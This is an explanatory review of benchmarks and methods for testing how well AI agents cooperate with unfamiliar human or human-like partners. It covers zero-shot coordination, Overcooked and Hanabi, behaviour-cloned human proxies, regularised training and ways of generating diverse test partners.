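# Benchmarks for cooperation between AI agents and human or human-like partners

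## What does a cooperation benchmark measure?

A cooperation benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI agent works with partners it did not train with. The agent plays a cooperative game, usually a simplified video game or a card game, with a series of partners. These may be people, programs that imitate people, or agents from another laboratory. The team shares one score.

Cooperation needs a separate kind of test because of how most game-playing agents learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a two-player game it needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Training this way produced agents that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it tends to produce agents that play very well with their copies but badly with everybody else,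 and a score earned with a copy does not show this. The problem matters wherever machines must work with partners their designers did not choose, such as when cars from rival manufacturers meet at a junction or a household robot helps its owner.

### Opponents' mistakes and teammates' mistakes

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two tiny games drawn as trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, then a human goes left or right, and the end point they reach is worth a certain number of points.

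In the competitive game, the agent wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The agent plans for the worst case, so it goes right, where a competent human would limit it to 3. The human makes a mistake and takes the other path, and the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative game both players want a high number. The agent finds an 8 on the left side of the tree, assumes that the human will steer towards it, and goes left. The human slips again, and this time both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

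Against an opponent, the agent expects the best of the worst outcomes, which is 3, so a mistake by the human can only raise the result. With a teammate, it expects the best of the best outcomes, which is 8, so a mistake can only lower the result. The agent's own choice to go left also makes things worse. The result was 1, the lowest number in the tree, so going right could not have ended worse, and an agent that had foreseen the mistake would have had no reason to go left.

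The trees cover only teams that fail because the human plays badly, but two excellent players can also fail together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibrium strategies, from which no player gains by changing alone, are interchangeable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A chess program that learned one such strategy loses nothing when it meets an opponent who learned another. In a cooperative game, partners who learned different equilibrium strategies may do badly together, as the example of a corridor shows.

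### The vocabulary, in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor. Each can keep to their own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass and both receive a reward of 1; otherwise they collide and both receive 0. This is a *common-payoff game* because both people always receive the same reward.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the walker's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the walker may meet. "Always keep right" is a policy. The *return* is the total reward that the team earns in one game. In papers, J(π₁, π₂) usually denotes the average return of a team whose two players follow policies π₁ and π₂.

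"Both keep right" works perfectly, and so does "both keep left". Each is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow the same one.

In *self-play*, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. A walker that trains this way settles on one side by accident in its early attempts and then passes its copy every time, for an average return of 1. In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents that trained separately. Half of those pairs will have settled on opposite sides, so the average return drops to 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots, which learn to swerve left or right in training and then crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs. The loss comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of side, not from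 a lack of skill.

The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. Formally, BR(π₂) is the π that maximises J(π, π₂). If the partner always keeps left, the best response is to keep left, which earns 1. If the partner keeps left only seven times in ten, the best response is still to keep left, but it now earns 0.7 on average, and no policy can earn more. Best responses to different partners can also conflict. Keeping left fails with a partner that keeps right, so an agent that has to do well with both kinds of partner must either find out which one it has or fall back on something that works with anybody, such as slowing down.

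### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two lines of research deal with unfamiliar partners, and they differ over who the stranger is.

The older one is *ad hoc teamwork*. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of several passers-by who run to help a badly hurt cyclist in a foreign park. They do not know which of them has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language, yet they must divide the work at once. The paper's other example is a footballer who joins a pick-up game abroad and works out by watching whether the team needs a goalkeeper or a striker. The paper set the challenge of building one agent that can do this with teammates of any origin. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent could not agree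 on anything with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and everyone shares a goal, though some may have private aims that do not conflict with it.

*Zero-shot coordination*, in the strict sense, is narrower. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several firms that build self-driving cars. The designers can agree on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces, and the cars have no time to adjust to each other once they meet. The partner is therefore a stranger that trained independently by the same method.

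A small game from the same paper shows how much this matters. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine have no labels, so two players who both aim for a full point match only one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because the other player can reason the same way. Agents trained in self-play never choose it. They score the full point with copies of themselves, but they failed to coordinate when Hu and colleagues paired them with separately trained agents.

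If the partner instead comes from a population of self-play agents, each fixed on one of the nine full-point levers, the best response is to pick among those nine at random, as Treutlein and colleagues observe. The odd lever, which was the right choice in the previous case, would earn nothing. An agent that is ideal for zero-shot coordination can therefore be useless for ad hoc teamwork in the same game.

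The strict definition does not fully exclude prior agreements, although it was meant to. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an optimal method for the problem, as Hu and colleagues framed it, must sometimes break ties by an arbitrary rule that all the designers share, which amounts to a prior agreement. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas about a learning method, but not code, parameters or random seeds.

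Papers often blur the distinction between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) treats the terms as mostly synonymous. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) uses "zero-shot coordination" for work with any unseen partner, including people. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond et al., 2025) instead distinguishes the two by whether partners share a training method, as they do in zero-shot coordination but need not in ad hoc play. Hu and colleagues themselves give humans as an example of a novel partner, although humans are not trained by their algorithm. A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to its content, which depends on the partners it includes.

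### Overcooked

In the video game *Overcooked*, players steer cooks around a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research, with onions, dishes and soups as the only objects. Players fetch onions one at a time from a dispenser and put three in a pot, where the soup cooks for 20 time steps. Someone then brings a dish, fills it and carries it to the serving counter, and every player receives 20 points. At each step a player can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the cook is facing. Games in their experiments last 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the players served ten soups.

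None of the six actions lets players talk, so a player can learn what the partner intends only from the partner's movements, and a wrong guess wastes time. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one soup is ready and a second pot still lacks an onion. The human stands near both the finished soup and the dishes. The most efficient plan is for the human to turn back for the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human is clearly about to pick up a dish. As in the cooperative tree, the agent does badly if it assumes an optimal partner. It heads for a dish too, so both cooks are fetching dishes for one soup and nobody is filling the other pot.

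Each kitchen map is called a layout, and the five from the 2019 study remain standard. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, includes all five.

| Layout | The kitchen | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas with shared pots between them; one cook is closer to the onions, the other to the serving counter | Each can make soup alone, but the team does better if each does what their side makes quick |
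| Coordination Ring | A small ring, with onions, dishes and serving counter in one corner and pots in the opposite one | The cooks must agree on a direction of travel |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving counter on the other | Neither can serve a soup alone, so they must hand things across |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring with narrow aisles around a long central counter | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, which is not obvious |

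Coordination Ring poses the same problem as the corridor, but in a soup-making task. Players can go clockwise or anticlockwise equally well. The self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues had usually settled on one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept running into human partners until the human gave way.

### Hanabi

Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, but players in Hanabi, a card game for two to five people, can't see their own hands, which are what they most need to know. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees only the other players' hands.

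The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, which makes 25 the maximum. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand;
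- discard a card and draw a new one;
- play a card, possibly without knowing what it is.

A hint costs one of eight shared tokens. A discard wins a token back, and so does completing a stack. A card that does not fit on its stack costs the team one of three lives, and if all three go, the game ends. Under the published rules the score is then 0, however many cards the team had placed. (Some earlier research counted the cards placed before the failure, so older scores are not always comparable.)

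Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team wants to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank, which makes 50 facts. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to convey everything. Good players infer more by considering why a partner gave a particular hint. Suppose someone tells you only that one of your cards is red. You do not know its rank, but your partner would have little reason to mention the card unless you could play it, so you play it.

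Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse, which uses one token to get two cards played. Anna tells Carl that he holds a 2, knowing he will assume it can be played. The card is the red 2, which can't be played yet because the red 1 isn't on the table. Ben, whose turn comes between theirs, sees Carl's card and infers that the hint makes sense only if he himself holds the red 1. He plays his newest card, and Carl can then play the red 2.

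Such inferences work because players assume their partners have sensible reasons for what they do. Agents that train together can instead rely on arbitrary conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. This code was efficient for the pair, but a person who heard "red" would play the red card, and three such misreadings can reduce a good game's score to zero.

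Researchers also use Level-Based Foraging, in which agents walk around a small grid collecting food. They can pick up some of the food only by standing beside it together. In the usual cooperative test in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, three attackers try to score from the edge of the penalty area against one defender and a goalkeeper.

### Task, partners and score

Stone and colleagues' 2010 challenge included a procedure for comparing two agents. The evaluator draws a task at random from a range of tasks and a team at random from a pool of competent players. The evaluator then replaces one team member with the first agent, records the team's score, and does the same with the second agent. This is repeated many times, and each agent's scores are added up. The evaluator has to choose the tasks, the pool of players and the scoring method, and every later benchmark requires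 the same three choices.

Whether a benchmark result reflects cooperation depends on the task. Mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues argued that the agents may simply have been strong individual players. If so, these results don't show that self-play carries over to teamwork. A fast cook in the Asymmetric Advantages layout can also earn a decent return while ignoring the partner, and Wang and colleagues found that this layout and Forced Coordination barely distinguish between training methods.

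The choice of partners limits what a result means. In the procedure of Stone and colleagues, the winner is the better teammate only for the pool of partners used. They admit only players who belong to at least one team that reaches a minimum score, which excludes partners with whom no one could succeed but still leaves a very wide range. *JaxAHT* includes hand-written rule-based agents, agents trained by several methods and, for some games, programs derived from records of human play. An agent that does well with the first two groups may still do very badly with the third.

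Adding up raw returns allows a fair comparison between two agents with identical partners, but it does not show how good either agent is. A low return may come from a bad agent or from a partner with whom no agent could have done better. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the agent's return by the return of the best response to that partner, and *JaxAHT* does the same. In the corridor, the best response to the wavering walker gets 0.7, so an agent that gets 0.7 scores 0.7/0.7, or 1. The best response to the walker who always keeps left gets 1, so the same return scores only 0.7, because the agent collided three times in ten when it could have avoided it.

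## How is a test partner built from human play?

Researchers who build an agent for people would ideally test it with people, but that takes time and money, and no two laboratories can recruit the same players. Many tests therefore replace the person with a *human proxy*, a program trained on records of human play. A proxy can play any number of games, and every laboratory can use the same one. It should choose the actions that people choose, and it should also play sensibly in situations the records do not cover. The simplest method imitates people fairly well but fails in unfamiliar situations, and most later work tries to fix that without making the proxy less humanlike.

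### Copying moves in Overcooked

*Behaviour cloning* trains a neural network to predict what a person did at each moment of a recorded game. The network takes the situation as input and gives each possible action a probability. Training raises the probability of the action the person took.

To build their Overcooked proxies, Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people in games of about 1,200 steps. They threw out games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. This left 76 games, 12 to 17 per layout, with the fewest for Forced Coordination. Each game yields two sequences of actions, one per player, for a total of about 36,000 steps per layout.

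Because that is very little data for a neural network, Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, the position of the nearest pot that already holds two onions, and the direction the player is facing.

They then divided each layout's games at random into two halves and trained a separate clone on each half. They let agents practise with one clone, the training partner, and held back the other as the test partner. Without the split, an agent could practise with the same program it is later tested with, and a high score might only mean that the agent had learned that program's quirks.

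The split only partly solves this. Both clones copy the same pool of players, use the same network design and receive the same 64 numbers, so they probably share many quirks. Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was very likely closer to the test clone than to a real person. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that an agent trained with one clone can easily exploit another, and they did not use a held-out clone to judge such agents.

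### Why clones freeze

The Overcooked clones sometimes got stuck, for example when two of them repeatedly walked into each other. This happens because clones learn only from records of human play, and people rarely keep bumping into each other for long. A small mistake puts a clone in a situation slightly unlike any in the records, where its output is little better than a guess, so the next situation may be even less familiar. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *distributional shift*.

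These clones also have no memory, because their network receives only the current situation. If a clone tries to walk forward while somebody is in the way, its cook does not move. The situation stays the same, so walking forward remains the most likely action.

Carroll and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that makes a clone take a random action when it has been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect. On the first three layouts, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much lower, and Carroll and colleagues call them very poor models of people there.

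A clone also cannot adapt to its partner. In Cramped Room, self-play agents stick to one route when carrying soup to the serving counter, even when somebody is standing in it. People learn this during the game and keep clear, but the clone cannot because its input has no record of what its partner did earlier.

Researchers still use the 2019 games, 76 in total across five kitchens, to build proxies for testing new agents. *JaxAHT* cloned its human-like Overcooked partners from them, and so did Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

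### Adding skill at a price

More data would help, but probably less than one might expect. Chess has plenty of it. The Maia networks copy chess players of a given rating, each from roughly 10 million games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the strongest, which copies players rated 1900 to 1999, clearly plays below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead either. Good players plan, and a clone only reproduces moves that look typical. (The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy, because different players make different blunders and these largely average out.)

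The remedy of Jacob and colleagues is to let the program look for better moves but charge it for departing from the clone. It chooses the policy π that maximises

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ π_clone).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number λ is the price of a departure. The best policy under this rule gives each action a a probability proportional to

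π_clone(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the score the program expects after that action.

Suppose a Hanabi clone would give a hint 80% of the time and discard 20% of the time, and the program calculates that discarding is worth one point more. The probability of discarding rises to 22% with λ at 10, to 40% with λ at 1, and to 97% with λ at 0.2. An action that the clone never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

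Jacob and colleagues found that, up to a point, the extra strength also made the program better at predicting human moves. In chess, the strongest Maia network correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of players at its own rating. With a well-chosen λ, search raised this to 54.3%, and in Go a similar clone improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the plain clone and still predicted people better. When the penalty was too weak, it predicted moves less accurately than the clone. The gain in chess was larger for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more deeply and that a model without planning misses part of what they do. In Hanabi, the method also scored much higher than the clone and predicted human moves at least as well.

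Varying λ can also produce partners of different skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from a Hanabi clone that averaged 19.72 points with copies of itself. It generated games at several values of λ and trained one network on all of them, with λ as an extra input. The network averaged 21.81 points with λ set to 10 and 22.66 with λ set to 1. An agent that practised with this range of partners later did better with expert human players than one that had practised with a plain clone. The improvement cannot be credited to the partners alone, because the better agent also stayed close to human play in its own training and searched for better moves during the game.

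### The Hanabi proxies

The most thoroughly documented human proxies are the four that Dizdarević and colleagues built for their Hanabi challenge, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The team built them from records of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website where enthusiasts play.

The first step was again to train a clone, but with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the game so far and can therefore take account of what its partner did earlier. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Dizdarević and colleagues shuffled them at random during training to get more training examples from each game. After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, and they kept the version with the highest average score.

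The clones were fragile even with so many games to copy. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero about 71% of the time. They could learn little from the records about how to recover from a disaster, because the records contain no game that a team lost outright. The lowest recorded score is 1 for two players and 2 for three.

The second step was reinforcement learning in self-play, starting from the clone. On its own, this is the kind of training that produces private codes such as "red means play your newest card". To prevent that, Dizdarević and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the clone. They call the method human-data-regularised IPPO, or HDR-IPPO, and training minimises this loss:

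L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · KL(π_clone(· | h) ‖ π_θ(· | h))

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the proxy's network, which start out equal to the clone's, and π_θ is the policy they produce.
- h is the history of the game as one player has experienced it: everything that player has observed and done.
- L_IPPO is the loss of Independent Proximal Policy Optimisation, a standard learning method. It falls when actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much the policy can change in one update, and "independent" means that each player learns from its own view and treats its teammates as part of the environment.
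- The KL term compares the clone's probabilities with the proxy's after the same history. If the clone is evenly split between two hints and the proxy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the term is only 0.02. If the proxy has moved to 99% and 1%, it is 1.6. The term is thus largest when the proxy has almost abandoned something that the clone often does.
- λ sets the balance. At 0 the loss is that of ordinary self-play, and at 1 only resemblance to the clone counts. The four proxies used values from 0.1 to 0.3.

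After this training, the three-player proxies scored zero in only 0.27% of games, and their average score rose by about 15 points, to 21. The two-player clones had scored zero less often, in 11% and 18% of games. The two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games and averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points. The people in the records averaged 23.1 points with two players and 22.9 with three, so the two-player proxies come close to human scores, while the three-player proxies remain about two points short.

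Dizdarević and colleagues also trained eight two-player agents from a single clone, varying only λ. They measured how often each agent's top-ranked move matched the move a person had made, and had each agent play 5,000 games with copies of itself.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games with zero points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
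| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4%. The agent trained without a penalty scored higher with copies of itself than the clone did with its own copies, but it did badly with the clone because it had developed its own conventions. At the highest penalties, the clone's fragility begins to return. Penalties around 0.2 keep most of the resemblance and remove the failures.

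### How human are they?

The most direct check is to have the proxies predict moves in human games not used in training. The final two-player proxies predicted the person's move 63% of the time, and the three-player proxies about 44%. Hanabi often allows several sensible moves, so a wrong prediction may still be a reasonable choice. With two players, the person's move was among the proxy's four most likely moves 95% of the time. The plain clones predicted the exact move more often, at 67% with two players and 51% with three. The chess and Go programs of Jacob and colleagues became both stronger and better at predicting people, whereas these proxies gained strength but lost a little accuracy.

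Dizdarević and colleagues also paired the proxies with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies as teammates, so the proxies evidently still interpret and use the clone's conventions. An agent trained without the penalty improved only from 3.99 to 6.93 with two proxies, but it had not yet relearned the game, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Training also started from the clone, and the loss measured the proxies against it, so good play with the clone mainly confirms that the penalty worked and is weaker evidence about people.

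The two proxies hint about as often as people do. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when a hint token was available, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. But these are averages, and two players who hint equally often may mean quite different things by their hints, so a proxy that hints in a code people don't know could still match them.

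Finally, Dizdarević and colleagues went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed human conventions. Many of the errors also looked human. For example, a proxy gave a hint that resembled a standard warning not to discard a 2, in a position where the warning did not apply. But in the same game, a proxy repeatedly failed to play a blue 3 after its partner had hinted at it. A single game is limited evidence of how closely the proxies resemble human players.

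A larger limitation is that the recorded players all follow the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies that players on hanab.live learn. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that these conventions are a set of techniques that players combine differently, rather than a single strategy. That is fair, but a family that learned Hanabi from the rule sheet plays very differently, and no proxy represents them. The two proxies for each number of players also play well together, which makes them more like two versions of one player than two kinds of player.

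The paper reports no games between the proxies and people, which it calls the ultimate validation and leaves to future work. For now, a high score on the challenge's leaderboard means that an agent works well with a good imitation of H-Group players. We don't yet know whether people would rank the agents in the same order.

### People who played with bots

In 2026 *JaxAHT* applied human-regularised reinforcement learning to Level-Based Foraging, the grid game in which some food takes two players to collect. It recruited 180 people online, who each played two warm-up games and then eight recorded ones, for a total of 1,440 recorded games. A game lasted at most 50 steps and advanced only when the person acted, so there was no time pressure.

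The partner in these games was always a program. Most of the programs followed simple rules, such as "go to the nearest food", and one kind waited beside the food until the person had taken up position. The Overcooked and Hanabi records, by contrast, show people playing with people. Recording people with programs has an advantage, because the proxy will be paired with AI agents and people may well treat a machine differently from another person. But the proxy may also pick up habits that suited these particular bots, such as taking the lead, which people soon learn to do when their partner always waits.

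The developers then removed participants who did not seem to be playing in good faith: those with more than 35% unsuccessful actions, those who waited on more than 15% of their turns, and those who scored zero in at least five of their eight games. This left 1,299 games. Such filters may also remove beginners, and waiting is sometimes correct in a game that needs two players at the same spot. The Overcooked records went through a similar filter for low scores. Proxies made from either set therefore resemble reasonably competent players, but an assistant in someone's home would also have to work with less competent people.

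### Many partners instead of one

A clone trained on many people's games tends to blend them into one player. Suppose half the people in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A clone without memory may learn to choose each direction with equal probability, and so switch direction from one lap to the next, even though none of the people it learned from did so.

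Liang and colleagues distinguish between players with a *generative model*, a program that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind. Theirs is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder summarizes one player's behavior in a recorded game as a list of 16 numbers, called z. Its decoder uses z and what the player has experienced so far to predict the player's next action. The numbers have no assigned meanings and come to reflect whatever helps prediction, which may include skill, speed or a preferred route.

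In the form given by Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, training maximises

E[Σ log p(a_t | z, h_t)] − β · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The sum is high when the decoder gives high probability to the actions a_t that the player took. The KL term keeps the encoder's output q close to N(0, I), a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions, and β sets the weight of this term. (The 2024 paper prints a plus sign before β, evidently a misprint.) Because of the KL term, a z drawn at random from the bell curve is likely to fall in a region that the decoder has been trained on. Each draw gives a new partner, often a mixture of players in the data.

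The method, called GAMMA, can learn from human games, simulated games or both. Liang and colleagues had 100,000 simulated games for each model but at most a few dozen human games per layout. They combined the two with a procedure they call human-adaptive sampling. They trained the model on simulated games, encoded the human games, and averaged the resulting values of z. They then drew new partners from a bell curve centred on that average, and adjusted the decoder with the human games.

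They trained agents with the generated players as partners, then judged the players by how well those agents did with 80 people recruited online. The test kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a new variant with tomatoes as well as onions, in which a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The simulated population in the table, the best of three they tried, consists of agents trained to behave differently from one another.

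| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Simulated population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| The same model, adapted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The adapted model came first in both kitchens, but its lead over the plain clone in Multi-strategy Counter could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Trained on human games alone, the generative model beat the clone in one kitchen and scored lower in the other. A few dozen games are probably too few for a model to learn the variety of human play. In the adapted model, most of the variety comes from simulated agents, and the human games only shift it toward human play.

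A generative model also cannot make up for gaps in its training data. One of the other simulated populations never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the model trained on it. Agents that practised with either the population or the model did badly with people in the tomato kitchen.

The study shows that generated partners are useful to practise with, but it does not show that any of them plays like a person. Liang and colleagues used an ordinary held-out clone for their automatic tests, rather than a generated partner, and treated games with people as the gold standard.

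A generative model would be useful in a test because it can be searched for partners that an agent handles badly. Chaudhary and colleagues do this during training, with a method called GOAT. A second program, the adversary, picks values of z that maximise the agent's *regret*, which they define as the return the generated partner earns with a copy of itself minus the return it earns with the agent. An incompetent partner also fails with its own copy, so choosing it produces no regret. This leaves competent cooks that the agent cannot work with.

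The adversary can change z but not the decoder, which learned only from cooperative games. Chaudhary and colleagues expect this to rule out partners that sabotage the team on purpose. That is reasonable, but a search for failures may push z towards values that were rare in the data, where the decoder is least reliable. Their model also learned from simulated agents, so some of the partners that expose weaknesses may not resemble any human cook.

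## How are diverse test partners built without human data?

Records of human play exist for only a few games, and a proxy trained on them can only resemble the people who took part. Researchers therefore also make partners from scratch, either by writing rules or by reinforcement learning, which works in any game a computer can simulate. Making these partners usefully diverse is difficult because many of them may play slightly differently but still require the same behavior from a teammate.

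### Partners that only look different

The easiest way to get many partners is to run self-play many times, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Different seeds can produce different habits, as they do for the walkers in the corridor. In Overcooked, however, Wang and colleagues compared populations of agents that differed in seed, training settings and network design, and found that they had learned similar behaviour. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, where separate self-play runs often arrived at the same strategy. These agents worked well with each other but often scored close to zero with agents from other training methods. In a test made up of such partners, an agent could score well just by sharing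 their habits.

Researchers can instead reward a population for taking different actions or paths, but this can fail too, because a good set of test partners needs several different best responses, and partners that act differently may share one. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two players score only if they go to the same landmark, A or B. If the generated teammates all walk to A by different routes, an agent that always goes to A does well with each of them but fails with a teammate that heads for B. The paper calls such differences superficial because one best response suits all these partners.

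### Hand-written and half-trained partners

A programmer who knows the game can write diverse test partners by hand. The *JaxAHT* library includes rule-based cooks that each follow a role in the kitchen. For Hanabi, it includes a published collection of rule-based bots and a separate bot called SmartBot. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) uses 15 handwritten partners for a game in which two players score by meeting in a corner of a grid. One partner always walks to the nearest corner, and another always walks to the farthest. A third goes to corner A 55% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three corners.

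The tester knows exactly what a hand-written partner does, so a failure is easy to explain. Even simple partners can be hard to work with. *Evaluating The Rainbow DQN Agent In Hanabi With Unseen Partners* reports that agents trained in self-play with Rainbow, a standard learning algorithm, cooperated poorly with simple rule-based bots. Agents trained with the bots instead no longer scored well with copies of themselves. However, somebody has to write new rules for every game, which becomes difficult in complicated ones, and the rules cover only behaviour that the programmer thought of.

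Partners should also vary in skill. The usual way to get weaker ones is to save *checkpoints*, copies of an agent from earlier in its training. The training method Fictitious Co-Play made this popular, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) saves five checkpoints for each of ten partners. Checkpoints take almost no extra computation, since training passes through these stages anyway. But a half-trained network may not make the same mistakes as a human beginner, who at least knows the goal of the task, such as getting soup to the counter.

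### Giving each partner its own preferences

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit of Wang and colleagues, makes partners by giving them tastes. It assumes that a reward function can represent what a future partner wants. Its developers list events that can happen in the game and attach a bonus or penalty to some of them. The partner then receives

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where r is the game's ordinary reward, φ_j is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the bonus or penalty for that event. The program draws the weights at random from a short menu. These are the events in Overcooked that can carry one:

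| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Putting an ingredient in a pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Serving a soup | −20, 0 |
| Standing still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |

A cook with a weight of 10 on dishes will readily fetch them. A cook with a weight of −20 on serving has no reason to serve soup itself, because the penalty cancels the 20 points a soup earns, but it still benefits when its teammate serves one.

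Random preferences could produce a partner that ruins the game. ZSC-Eval therefore gives a non-zero weight to at most three events and lets no weight exceed 20 in absolute value. It also keeps the ordinary reward r in the sum, so that every partner gains something from serving soup. This incentive is sometimes weak, because the ordinary reward can be scaled down to a tenth. A soup is then worth 2 points to the partner, while taking a dish from the dispenser may be worth 10. ZSC-Eval also discards any partner that cannot complete a single delivery even with its best response, and this check matters more when the ordinary reward is scaled down.

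That best response comes from the same training run. Each new partner learns alongside a companion that receives only the ordinary reward, and each uses its own reinforcement learning. If the partner avoids serving, the companion earns more by learning to serve. Training ideally ends when neither can gain by changing alone, so the companion is then at least approximately the best response to the partner. In Overcooked, this procedure yields up to 194 candidates.

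### Choosing partners by their best responses

Many of these candidates are near-duplicates, so a test that included them all would give too much credit to an agent that suited the most common kind. Wang and colleagues therefore select a small subset based on the companions.

They count how often each event happens when a companion plays with its partner, and write the counts as a vector θ. For every pair of companions i and j they calculate the dot product K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, which is large when the two do similar things. The *best-response diversity* of a set is the determinant of the table of these products:

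BR-Div = det K, which for two companions is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂².

Suppose there are only two events, fetching and serving, and every vector has length 1. A partner that only fetches has the vector (1, 0), and one that only serves has (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0² = 1. If the second partner's vector is instead (0.96, 0.28), it also mostly fetches. The dot product is then 0.96, and the determinant falls to 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08. ZSC-Eval selects the first pair because its determinant is higher, even if the partners in the second pair look very different.

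The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two vectors, or the squared volume when there are more than two. If one companion's behaviour is an exact mixture of the others', the shape is flat and the determinant is 0. Vectors of real event counts do not have length 1, and the published formula does not rescale them, so a companion that does more of everything also raises the score.

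There are about six quadrillion ways to choose ten partners from 176 candidates, which is too many to try. ZSC-Eval instead repeatedly draws random subsets, using a method that favours those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds.

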